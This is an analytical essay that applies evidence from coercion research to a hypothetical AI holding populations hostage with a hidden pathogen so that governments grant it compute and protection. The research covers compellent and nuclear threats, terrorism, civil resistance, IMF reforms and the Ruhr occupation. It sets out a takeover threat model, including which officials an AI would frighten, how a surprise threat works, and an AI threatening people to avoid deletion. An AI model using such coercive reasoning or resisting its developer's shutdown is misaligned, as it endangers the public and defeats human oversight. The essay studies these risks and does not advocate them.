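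An AI that depended on human electricians and suppliers would have a similar reason for moderation. But Olson's bandit is moderate only if he expects to stay. If he thinks he will soon lose the territory, he does better to seize everything at once. An AI that expected to replace its human workers in three years would also have a short horizon, at least in dealing with those workers.

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, draws on detailed research on Greece in the 1940s and argues that civilians tend to collaborate with whichever side controls the place where they live. Their sympathies matter less, and are often a result of that control. A village that favours the rebels may still inform for the army once the army has a garrison there.

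This is strong evidence against the idea that people must accept a ruler before they will help him. But Kalyvas also found that indiscriminate violence works badly. If an army burns every house in a village after an ambush, a villager who stayed out of the fighting loses his home anyway, and he may be safer joining the rebels. Threats produce collaboration when the people who comply are spared. To spare them, an armed group has to know who complied and who didn't, and it usually learns this from local people who denounce their neighbours.

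A threat of an epidemic is about as indiscriminate as a threat can be. An electrician who worked hard for the AI would die with everyone else if the legislature voted down the repeal the AI demanded. An AI could try to be selective by learning who was obstructing it and threatening those people individually. It might not need informers to find them, but it would still have no armed force stationed where they live.

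The economist Timur Kuran adds another reason why people might obey a ruler they reject. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes *preference falsification*, or misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. If everyone expects everyone else to obey, anyone who refuses will be alone and easy to punish, so people may all go on obeying a government that almost none of them supports. Hume made a similar point when he wrote that a tyrant's power beyond his own strength could rest on "the presumed opinion of others".

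Kuran's 1991 article on the East European revolutions, *Now Out of Never*, uses a ten-person society to show how suddenly such obedience can end. Suppose the ten are technicians at the data centre, and each will stop work once a certain share of the group has stopped. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first stops regardless, which brings the share to 10%, and nobody follows. But if one of the two technicians at 20% has a bad week and her threshold drops to 10%, she stops too. The share is then 20%, so the other one joins, and this continues until nine of the ten have stopped. Only one person's threshold changed, and an outsider could not have seen the difference in advance.

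So an AI that saw everyone complying would not know how secure it was. But Kuran's model doesn't fully fit a threat of mass harm. Refusing a dictator becomes safer as more people do it, because the secret police can't arrest them all. When enough technicians refuse an AI, however, its demand fails and everybody is in danger. Spreading refusal weakens their employer's sanctions but makes the AI's threat more pressing. Some technicians might therefore react to the first refusals by working harder, which never happens in the ten-person example.

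### How often mass refusal succeeds

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article that Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan expanded into a book in 2011, provides the best-known figures on organised refusal. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly attempts to remove a government, end an occupation or win secession. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap mainly to participation. More people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied movement is more likely to include relatives and friends of the officials and soldiers the government needs. The advantage was large for campaigns against a country's own government but only slight for campaigns against an occupier, which an AI coercer perhaps resembles more.

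Chenoweth's 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. The long-run success rates barely changed, at about 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, but both kinds had recently become less successful. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s and less than 34% of the time after 2010. The rate for violent campaigns fell further, to about 8%. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and governments became better at dividing and outlasting their opponents. Chenoweth has also qualified the "3.5% rule", an earlier observation that no government had withstood a campaign with that share of the population taking part at its peak. Movements in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 exceeded 3.5% and failed.

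Researchers also disagree about what counts as nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), point out that many uprisings without weapons still involved riots and attacks on police stations, and they find that rioting was associated with political liberalisation. This complicates the advice to stay peaceful, but it matters less to the question of whether rulers can continue to rule when people stop cooperating.

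About half of the nonviolent campaigns failed even over the long run, and these were cases where people had already managed to organise. But these campaigns sought large political changes. An AI could lose its computing power through something far less ambitious, such as a few dozen people at a data centre doing their jobs badly.

### Officials who drag their feet

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more cases than they have time for, and their superiors can't watch every decision. They develop shortcuts, such as checking only some forms properly and putting off some callers. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

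Such discretion can also help the coercer. Under the repeal in the made-up case, inspectors are supposed to stop checking who rents computers, and an overworked inspector may be glad to do so. Laziness helps the AI when it wants people to do less, but hurts it when it wants them to do more, such as find replacement parts during a shortage. Obeying an order to leave the AI alone also takes no effort, although an intelligence officer who hates the policy has many ways to keep looking for the weapon.

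In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates asked what determines how hard American public employees work. They distinguish shirking (putting in less effort) from sabotage (working against the policy). They found that supervisors had limited influence, and that employees' own attitudes to the work and those of their colleagues mattered more. Most employees worked hard because they believed in what they were doing.

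This finding has mixed implications for an AI coercer. A government department that had lost its supervisors would probably keep running for a while on its employees' sense of purpose. But if they thought they were now serving a mass murderer, the same sense of purpose might lead them to sabotage the work, and supervisors would have trouble stopping them. Much would depend on how employees saw their own jobs, since repairing a server for the AI is physically the same work as repairing one for a bank.

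### One official's choice

An example with invented numbers shows how these motives might combine. An official is told to help carry out a concession. If she complies, she loses 1 in effort and self-respect. If the demand fails, the AI carries out its threat and each person, including her, loses 10,000. For now, suppose she cares only about herself.

What the threat is worth to her depends on the chance that her own refusal would make the difference between success and failure. Call that chance *q*. She should comply when

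10,000*q* + (chance of punishment × penalty) > 1,

where the punishment is whatever her own superiors do to people who shirk.

| The official's position | Weight of the AI's threat | Weight of her superiors' punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of very many (*q* = 1 in 100,000), nobody punishes shirking | 0.1 | 0 | She shirks |
| Hard to replace (*q* = 1 in 100), nobody punishes shirking | 100 | 0 | She complies |
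| One of very many, superiors punish shirking with chance 0.2 and penalty 10 | 0.1 | 2 | She complies |

In the first row, the inconvenience of doing the work outweighs the threat of death for her. Everybody in her position can reason the same way, so the demand may fail even though each of them would gladly have accepted a loss of 1 to prevent the harm. The AI can't solve this by threatening more people, because her own death is a loss of 10,000 to her whether the AI would kill a million people or a billion.

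In the last row, a modest penalty from her employer weighs twenty times as much as the AI's threat, because the penalty depends on what she does herself. But the head of government's agreement may decide the whole matter, and if *q* is one half for him, the threat weighs 5,000. A coercer would therefore do best to frighten the few people whose decisions matter most and let them pass the demand down as an ordinary instruction, with the usual salaries and disciplinary procedures attached. Wartime occupiers did much the same when they kept existing ministries running.

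The 0.2 chance of punishment in the table may be too low to have this effect. Tyler cites an estimate that people largely ignore a punishment when they think its likelihood is below about 30%. If that applied to the official, the weight of 2 would fall to zero and she would shirk again. In theory, the government could raise the weight to 3 by increasing either the chance of punishment to 0.3 or the penalty to 15. The research Tyler reviews suggests that increasing the chance would work better, since people respond much more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. That research deals mostly with crime, however, and an office manager may notice idleness more easily than the police notice burglary. Rewards might work better still. In a study of employees that Tyler co-wrote, both rewards and sanctions affected whether people followed the rules, but their job performance depended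 mainly on rewards.

Superiors also have to be willing to punish disobedience. A supervisor who dislikes the concession can overlook a missed deadline, and the superior who could punish him for that may dislike it too. Hume's point about the mamluks applies at every level. The leadership can get much of a concession carried out if most managers treat it as routine, but perhaps very little if they see it as treason.

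### When fear looks like a duty

Few officials are as selfish as the one in the example, and changing that assumption makes a great difference. Suppose the threat covers ten million other people and she gives a stranger's loss one-thousandth of the weight she gives her own. Even at *q* = 1 in 100,000, their losses add

(1/100,000) × 10,000,000 × (1/1,000) × 10,000 = 1,000

to the value of complying. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used similar reasoning in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) to explain why people bother to vote when one vote so rarely decides an election. The official now has a strong reason to comply even if nobody is watching her, and this time the reason does grow with the number of people under threat.

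An official's concern for strangers is probably the main weakness in the idea that each implementer will leave the work to others. But that concern helps the AI only if she believes that complying will save them. If she thinks the concession will put the AI beyond anyone's control and lead to a worse disaster, her concern gives her a reason to refuse or even sabotage the work. A department of unselfish people might therefore shirk very little but still be bitterly divided over whether to comply.

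Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that fear can create a real obligation to the person one fears. A promise to pay a ransom in exchange for one's life can be binding, he thought, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it. Most people today would probably say that a kidnapper has no right to the money, even if the family is right to pay. Similarly, an official could feel a duty to her neighbours to keep the servers running without feeling that she owed the AI anything. She would then have no reason to continue once a vaccine removed the threat.

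A government could try to strengthen this sense of duty. Gerschewski (2018) notes that non-democratic regimes generally need to offer a persuasive reason for their existence. A government carrying out a concession could say that it was keeping people alive. Tyler's work suggests that it should also explain the decision, listen to objections and treat everyone alike. Many officials who would have resented a secret order might comply if a legislature had debated the demand in public and voted to accept it, but opponents of the concession would also learn from the debate what to obstruct.

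Fear may also fade. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced offences until people realised that the police were still unlikely to catch them. Officials might likewise begin to doubt the AI's threat after several quiet years. Their belief in it could last longer, though, because testing the AI might get a great many people killed, whereas drivers could test the police at little risk.

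A widely shared sense of duty may not be enough to uphold a hands-off guarantee, since one determined technician might be able to break it. Tyler reports that a sense of injustice plays a large part in leading people into terrorism, and that they don't usually turn to it because of calculations of cost and benefit. Some people would see the AI's survival as an intolerable injustice, whatever their government had promised.

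## The statistical record of coerced concessions

Nobody has counted how often officials carry out concessions to a coercer they regard as illegitimate. Researchers have covered parts of the problem by counting how often states gave in to military threats, how often terrorist groups achieved their aims, and how often governments completed reforms they had promised to a lender.

### Threats between states

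Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, presents a dataset of 210 episodes in which a state demanded that another state change something and threatened military force if it refused. The success rates, counting only full compliance, were as follows:

| Episodes | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Coercer outspent the target on its military | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
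| Coercer didn't outspend the target | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Coercer had a nuclear advantage | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Coercer had no nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer mobilised troops or made another show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| Coercer made no show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger coercers did worse, as theories about assurance and reputation predict. But these comparisons don't adjust for other factors, and *selection effects* could produce the same pattern, because disputes that reach an explicit threat aren't a random sample of all disputes.

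To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong state has disputes with 100 others. Sixty of them anticipate a threat and give way before the state makes one. It threatens the other 40, and 14 comply. A weak state also has 100 disputes. Ten of its opponents give way early, and it threatens only the 20 it thinks it can frighten, of whom 12 comply. A researcher who counts only the disputes that involved threats would find that the strong state succeeded 35% of the time and the weak one 60%. Yet the strong state got its way in 74 disputes and the weak one in 22.

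The figures also depend on what Sechser counted. He included only threats that one state made to another, with an explicit demand, when the two were not already at war. He coded full compliance if the target met the main substance of the demand, and he coded separately whether the coercer took what it wanted by force. The American threat to Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, although the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Ninety-nine episodes involved demands for policy changes, such as lower tariffs or the admission of weapons inspectors, and 15 involved demands for reparations. These demands are the closest equivalents to the policy changes and transfers that an AI might demand.

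Sechser's data include no equivalent of a hands-off guarantee, because he left out demands that a target could satisfy by doing nothing, which he regards as deterrence. He notes that two studies of deterrence, both about protecting a third country from attack, found success rates of about 59% and 50%, but he considers the comparison with his own rate of 41.4% only tentative. Those studies also counted a threat as successful if the attack never came. An AI that depends on people for electricity and spare parts needs them to provide these as well as refrain from attacking.

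The dataset's main weakness for the present question is that it doesn't record how long concessions lasted. In 1997 the United States threatened Iraq to get weapons inspectors readmitted, and Iraq complied. In 1998 the United States made the same demand with another threat, but failed. These appear in the dataset as one success and one failure, though a reader interested in persistence would treat them as a single concession that lapsed within about a year. Germany's reparations after the First World War likewise appear as several episodes, because Britain and France issued a new threat each time they made new demands.

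### Whether nuclear blackmail works

Nuclear threats against cities are the closest state precedent for the threats an AI could make with a contagious weapon. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are unusually bad at extracting concessions. In their view, threats made for that purpose work better if the coercer could seize what it demands anyway, or if carrying out the punishment would do the coercer little harm. A nuclear weapon can't seize a city intact, and a state that used one to win a dispute would face sanctions, isolation and a rush by other states to arm themselves.

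*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion (2017), tests this more strictly. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the coercer used no force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. After adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, the estimated success rates were 29% and 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The results are therefore evidence that nuclear weapons don't make threats more likely to succeed, but they don't show that the weapons make success less likely. Sechser and Fuhrmann also list only ten successes, from seven crises. Three of the ten are the American, British and French threats over the heavy artillery around Sarajevo in 1994, when nobody threatened to use a nuclear weapon.

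Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether selection could explain the result. If nuclear states made threats only over the hardest issues, they would fail more often even if their weapons helped. But 51% of the demands by nuclear states concerned territory or leadership, which states usually care about most, compared with 72% of the demands by other states. Nuclear weapons gave no clear advantage in either high-stakes or low-stakes disputes, and a statistical model that jointly estimated whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave much the same answer. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich 2017), a review of their book, notes that they also looked at 348 territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995, with or without an explicit threat. Nuclear-armed states won concessions in 35% of them and other states in 36%. This gives some reassurance that the dataset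 isn't missing many successes that involved no explicit threat.

Part of this argument applies to an AI. It couldn't use a disease to seize a working data centre, and carrying out its threat would kill the technicians who keep its machines running. Other parts apply less well. Sechser and Fuhrmann stress that a coercer's survival is rarely at stake when it makes a demand, so the target doubts that it would accept the consequences of using nuclear weapons. An AI that expects its developer to delete it may have nothing to lose. It also has no trading partners to offend, at least at first.

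Downes and Glaser object that most of these cases have nothing to do with nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 working paper, they examined 50 pairings of a nuclear-armed coercer and a target in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and found a nuclear threat in only six. They made their own list of demands that a state had backed with a threat, open or implied, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten since 1945, of which they judge that three succeeded:

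| Year | Coercer and target | Demand | Could the target foresee a nuclear threat? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | No | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No | Failure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Yes | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Yes | Failure |
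| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Success |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | Failure |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | Success |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | Failure |
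| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over 20 suspects | Yes | Failure |

Britain and France did leave Suez, but Downes and Glaser, like most historians, attribute this to American economic pressure. Two of the other threats, in 1973 and over Vietnam in 1969, were so vague or badly executed that they barely count. With ten cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so the 30% is better treated as evidence that threats sometimes succeed than as a probability.

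The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's ordinary threats more effective, and find that it doesn't. Downes and Glaser ask what happens in the rare cases when a state threatens to use them. An AI coercer would make such a threat openly, so the second question is closer to its situation, though there is much less evidence on it.

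### Threats that come as a surprise

Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to whether the target could foresee the threat, an explanation they also give in the published version of their paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). In most crises both sides can back out at several points. A target that stays in the dispute knowing its opponent has nuclear weapons has already taken them into account. By the time the coercer makes the threat, the targets that were easiest to frighten have backed out, and those that remain are about as determined as the coercer. The size of the arsenals then predicts little about the outcome, which depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how far the other will go.

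The main example is China in 1969. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, Moscow wanted to reopen border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao took little notice because he didn't think Moscow cared much about the border. In August, Soviet diplomats asked several governments, including that of the United States, how they would react to a strike on the real sites. When this leaked, Chinese leaders began evacuating cities, and in October they agreed to talk.

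A surprise threat differs because the target had no chance to back out beforehand. Japan's leaders had fought for more than three years without knowing that an atomic bomb existed. If the coercer making such a threat can do far more damage than it would suffer, Downes and Glaser expect that advantage to make success more likely. Going by their table, two of the four threats with an element of surprise succeeded, as did one of the other six. This fits their expectation, but ten cases are far too few to confirm it.

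An AI that revealed a hidden weapon would be making a surprise threat. No government would have chosen its policy on renting out computers with that weapon in mind, and officials who would have given way quietly if they had known about it would still be in their posts. If selection explains the low success rates of powerful states in Sechser's data, those rates would be a poor guide to how the first such threat would go. A second AI coercer would benefit less from surprise. Governments might also prepare for the first one, since people have been discussing the scenario in public for years.

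A coercer whose threat comes as a surprise also has more to prove. The Soviet Union had stayed out of the Suez crisis until it threatened Britain and France, so their leaders had no earlier Soviet conduct in the crisis to judge the threat by. They decided it was a bluff, and they were right, because Soviet missiles couldn't reach them. By contrast, the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when President Truman threatened to drop more atomic bombs. An AI that wanted to be believed might have to give officials a sample of the weapon or kill a number of people, which would make its promise to hold back harder to accept.

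The three successes required different things of the people who carried them out. China only had to return to the negotiating table, and it gave no ground in the talks that followed. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this Soviet success feeble, while Downes and Glaser reply that talks were all Moscow had demanded. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Japan had to give up the war. Its cabinet stayed deadlocked even after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria (historians still argue about which mattered more). Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock by asking his ministers to accept surrender. He had no power to compel them, but they deferred to the throne. The Americans could frighten the cabinet, but they depended on an authority the Japanese already respected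 to get it to accept.

In the Indian case, Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf made superficial concessions and soon went back on them. Downes and Glaser code this as a failure, but it might have counted as a partial success in a study that tracked outcomes for only a few weeks after the threat.

All of this evidence is old, and neither list includes the nuclear threats Russia made after invading Ukraine in 2022. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* that concern about nuclear risk then reached a level not seen since the Cuban crisis. Downes and Glaser discuss the war as one in which Russia might still use a nuclear threat to extract concessions from Ukraine.

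### Terrorist groups

Like an AI coercer, terrorists lack official standing and threaten civilians, and they rarely achieve their aims. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) compared the stated aims of 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations with what they had achieved. The groups accomplished three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. According to the Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah accomplished two of the three by expelling peacekeepers from Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces later, and the Tamil Tigers accomplished the third by partly succeeding in gaining control of areas of Sri Lanka. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers systematically failed, whatever they demanded.

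Abrahms's explanation is that people tend to judge an attacker's aims by the effects of the attack. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society and that concessions won't satisfy it. Officials may draw the same conclusion about an AI that threatens to kill most of the population, even if it wants only a data centre.

The 7% figure has several weaknesses. Groups that won and disbanded before 2001 could not appear on the State Department's list. Many listed groups wanted things that no government would grant under any pressure, such as the end of the state itself. A group can also fail in its main aim and still extract money, prisoners or a change of policy. William Rose and Rysia Murphy replied with the case of the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed about 190 people three days before a Spanish election. The opposition won and withdrew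 Spain's troops from Iraq. But it had promised to do so before the attack, so it is hard to say how much of the withdrawal was a concession to the bombers. Rose and Murphy did not claim that terrorism usually works, and Abrahms (2012) lists their article among those that found it ineffective.

Abrahms addressed some of the criticism in that later article by comparing 125 campaigns by violent groups, some against civilians and some against military targets. The campaigns against civilians were significantly less likely to obtain concessions from governments. This is better evidence than the original 28 groups, although groups that choose civilian targets may differ in other ways that he couldn't measure.

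Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, also objected that earlier studies lacked a suitable comparison group. She compared rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars with those that didn't. According to Slate (2015), the rebels who avoided terrorism won outright about 20% of the time, while the possible terrorist victories that Fortna concedes, such as the French withdrawal from Algeria, lie outside her data. Negotiated settlements were also much rarer for groups that used terrorism, and often gave them less. Terrorism's one advantage was that it helped rebels survive. In a summary of her argument, the Strauss Center adds that terrorism prolonged wars but reduced trust in the rebels and popular support for them, and spoiled their negotiations.

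*Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, however, argues that terrorism can help rebels coerce a much stronger government. The low success rates may also be due to the weakness of terrorist groups rather than the tactic itself, and an AI that could kill millions of people wouldn't have that weakness. No terrorist group has been able to make a comparable threat, so these studies don't show how a government would respond to one. They do suggest that threatening civilians makes a lasting settlement harder to reach, even for people who have supporters and can negotiate in person.

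Terrorists who take hostages usually ask for less than groups that want to change a country's policy, and they get what they ask for more often. In a 2009 study of hostage-taking from 1978 to 2005, Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler distinguished logistical success (carrying out the seizure as planned) from negotiation success (getting at least some of what the hostage-takers demanded). Terrorists' resources and choice of target affected logistical success, while negotiation success depended more on how they bargained, so a group can be very good at taking hostages and still win no concessions.

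A hostage-taker has advantages over an AI that uses an epidemic to coerce. Hostages can be released one at a time, so the other side can check each part of the bargain, and a single family, company or ministry can often grant what the hostage-taker wants. Paying a ransom or freeing a prisoner is also over in a day. These advantages don't help with a demand that thousands of people must keep meeting for years.

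### How the IRA's arms were given up

The Northern Ireland settlement shows what it took to make concessions last between a government and an armed group it had fought for decades. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the British government released paramilitary prisoners early and set up a government in which Irish nationalists and unionists (who want to remain part of the United Kingdom) would share power. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Provisional IRA, agreed to use its influence to get paramilitaries to give up their weapons within two years, but the IRA took seven.

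The IRA did not get the united Ireland it had fought for, and how much its violence gained is still disputed. But it had a constituency, which helped the settlement work. In a referendum, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement, so officials who released convicted bombers were carrying out terms the public had approved. Sinn Féin's leaders could persuade their own side to accept compromises. In January 2007, the party's members voted to support the police, whom many of them had long regarded as an enemy. The party also had seats and ministries to lose if the settlement collapsed.

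The IRA's political wing allowed British ministers to negotiate with elected politicians rather than with the IRA's commanders. Those politicians did not have complete control. A splinter group, the Real IRA, rejected the peace process and killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh four months after the Good Friday Agreement.

Neither side would take the other's word about weapons, and the IRA would not hand its arms to the British because that would have looked like surrender. So an independent commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, oversaw their disposal. In the meantime, two foreign politicians, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspected arms dumps. When de Chastelain reported in September 2005 that the IRA had disposed of its whole arsenal, a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister confirmed that they had watched it happen. Many unionists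 still wanted photographs, which the IRA had refused to allow.

The government could also take back part of what it had given. It released prisoners on licence, so it could return them to prison if they went back to violence, and it excluded groups that weren't keeping a ceasefire. It suspended the power-sharing government for a few months in 2000, when the IRA had not begun to disarm, and again from 2002 to 2007.

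An AI could perhaps find someone to verify its disarmament as de Chastelain verified the IRA's, and inspectors could watch it destroy a stock of a pathogen. They couldn't show that it had no more, but de Chastelain couldn't quite show that about the IRA either. He compared what he had seen with the security services' estimates. The IRA could have bought new guns the following year, but this was unlikely because its supporters no longer wanted a war and its leaders had careers in politics. An AI without a constituency would lack these restraints, and an inspector couldn't supply them. It would have to give people some other reason to think it wouldn't make the weapon again.

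### Reforms promised to the IMF

None of these studies measures implementation directly. The closest evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. A finance minister agrees to cut a subsidy, sell a state company or reform the tax office. Much of the work is then done by legislators, ministries and tax officials who weren't in the negotiations and may dislike the result. The Fund pays the loan in instalments and reviews progress before each one.

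Governments often don't finish the reforms they agree to in exchange for IMF loans. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) that governments met only about half of their structural conditions on time. These conditions require changes to laws and institutions rather than, say, a smaller deficit. Meeting a condition was also only weakly related to later progress on reform in that area. For example, a government can pass a bankruptcy law by the deadline but leave the courts without judges trained to apply it.

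*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), by Anna Ivanova and three colleagues, found that how well a programme fared depended mostly on the borrowing country. Programmes did worse where special interests were strong in parliament, the government was divided and the bureaucracy was ineffective. The number of conditions and the effort the IMF put in made little difference. If this holds for other kinds of pressure, an AI couldn't get much more out of a weak administration by adding demands or watching it more closely. It would get more by choosing a target with a competent civil service and a government that controls its legislature.

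But the IMF exerts financial pressure and doesn't threaten anyone with harm. A government whose programme stalls can lose a loan instalment, though the Fund often grants a waiver. A government whose population might die would surely try harder, so the figure of about half doesn't tell us how likely it would be to deliver. The Fund is also a lawful institution to which most countries belong, and governments apply for its loans. The political scientist James Vreeland argued in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that some governments want the conditions, because they can push through unpopular reforms and blame the Fund. For example, a finance minister who had long wanted to cut a subsidy could say that the IMF had insisted. Ministers would probably be less willing to tell voters that an AI had insisted, though one who already opposed checks on cloud customers might privately welcome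 the excuse.

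## How occupiers and inspectors got concessions carried out

The IMF can withhold a loan, but it can't arrest an official who obstructs a reform. Occupying armies can arrest officials, and they have often collected money, coal and labour from people who thought the occupiers had no right to it. How much they collected depended heavily on whether the existing authorities worked for the occupiers.

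### Coal from the Ruhr

After the First World War, Germany had to deliver coal to the victors as part of its reparations. The historian Sally Marks notes in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978) that Germany supplied 37.6 million of the 53.2 million tons due between January 1920 and January 1922, or about 71%. By January 1923 it had missed its monthly coal quota thirty-four times in thirty-six months. France and Belgium then sent engineers and soldiers into the Ruhr, the industrial district that mined most of Germany's coal, to collect what they were owed.

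Germany had also fallen far behind on timber deliveries, and the shortfall shows how hard it can be to tell unwillingness from inability. The government had ordered the timber at fixed prices in paper marks. When the mark lost its value, suppliers couldn't deliver at those prices, and until late July 1922 the government refused to let them renegotiate. The Allies took this as bad faith, and Marks agrees with them. But the suppliers' inability to deliver would also have given a government that wanted to miss its quota a very good excuse.

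On the first day of the occupation of the Ruhr, the French commander, General Jean Degoutte, set up a control mission, MICUM, to keep coal deliveries going, but he had no miners. The German government told the population not to cooperate. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley*, French soldiers arrested five leading mine owners for refusing to deliver coal, and two days later 75,000 workers at mines and steelworks went on strike. Railwaymen removed rails and blocked the lines with idle wagons and timber. When a railway strike began on the left bank of the Rhine, Degoutte put French railwaymen into the stations he needed most. A cable from Paris in the New Zealand Evening Post's *Left Bank of Rhine* (1923) reported hopes that junior German staff would work alongside them, so that France wouldn't have to send more railwaymen.

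Most of the German staff refused. France ended up sending five divisions, or 75,000 soldiers, along with thousands of administrators, engineers and railway workers, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The occupiers also expelled German officials and railwaymen together with their families, well over 100,000 people by most estimates. Coal output collapsed anyway, as figures in the Institute of Economics' *The Ruhr-Lorraine Industrial Problem* (1925) show:

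| Ruhr production, thousands of metric tons | Coal | Coke |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 1922 | 8,046 | 2,083 |
| January 1923 | 7,722 | 2,129 |
| April 1923 | 3,819 | 768 |
| August 1923 | 1,564 | 276 |
| December 1923 | 4,294 | 628 |
| February 1924 | 7,582 | 1,442 |

Guy Greer, who wrote the book, had worked on coal for the commission that supervised reparations. He reports that during the resistance the occupiers could do little except carry off coal and coke already lying at the pitheads. They never seriously considered running the mines with forced labour or soldiers, because the industry was too large and they had almost nobody who could direct the technical work. In 1922 the German government, though regularly in default, delivered 18.1 million tons to France, Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg. In 1923 the occupiers, with 75,000 soldiers, could collect only 7.6 million tons for the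 same countries.

The resistance lasted as long as the German government could pay for it. The government supported idle mines and factories with newly printed money, which ruined the currency. The occupiers sealed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany, and food ran short. *Ruhr Occupation* (2016), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, says 300,000 starving children went to live with farming families elsewhere in Germany. Gustav Stresemann, who had become chancellor in August, called off the resistance on 26 September 1923. By March 1924 coal output was back at its 1922 level.

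The miners went back to work for their usual German managers, with their own government's permission, and had presumably not come to accept French authority. In November the mine owners, led by the industrialist Hugo Stinnes, signed an agreement with MICUM to hand over about 18% of their output as reparations and pay taxes to the occupiers. In return, they could again ship and sell the rest, and the German government promised to repay them later. The owners now lost money whenever the mines stood idle, so the occupiers no longer had to force anyone to dig. In 1924 France and Luxembourg received 5.4 million tons of coke, compared with 5.8 million in 1922, although coal deliveries resumed on a much smaller scale.

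Accounts differ on whether the occupation paid. Greer, comparing coal deliveries with those of 1922, thought it had been "worse than useless" as a way of getting fuel. Marks calculates that the occupying powers made nearly 900 million gold marks after expenses, most of it once the resistance had ended. She compares total receipts with what France could have expected otherwise, which she thinks was nothing, since the British were proposing a four-year suspension of payments.

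The arrangement with the owners lasted less than a year. In 1924 an international settlement, the Dawes Plan, replaced it, and a committee that included German representatives took over decisions about deliveries. By then France needed American loans, so it had to accept terms that made it very hard to punish another default. The last troops left in August 1925.

France could demand a modest share and leave the owners a profit, as Olson's stationary bandit does, because its soldiers controlled every road and railway out of the Ruhr and could stop the owners from selling anything. An AI that tried the same bargain might fail without similar control.

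### What Germany took from Western Europe

Greer concluded from the Ruhr that military force could hardly solve an economic problem. The political scientist Peter Liberman disagreed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), where he compared the Ruhr with the German occupations of both world wars, Japan's empire in East Asia and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit modern industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. Popular resistance defeated only occupiers who held back from harsh repression for moral, economic or diplomatic reasons.

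In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Liberman's book, Alex Danchev reports Liberman's estimate that an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. If an ally would put 40% of its output into a war, a conquered country of the same size might contribute 20%. Danchev objects that this leaves out the enemies a conqueror makes. For example, Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war. His objection is a good argument against conquest, but it doesn't show that the conquered people refused to work.

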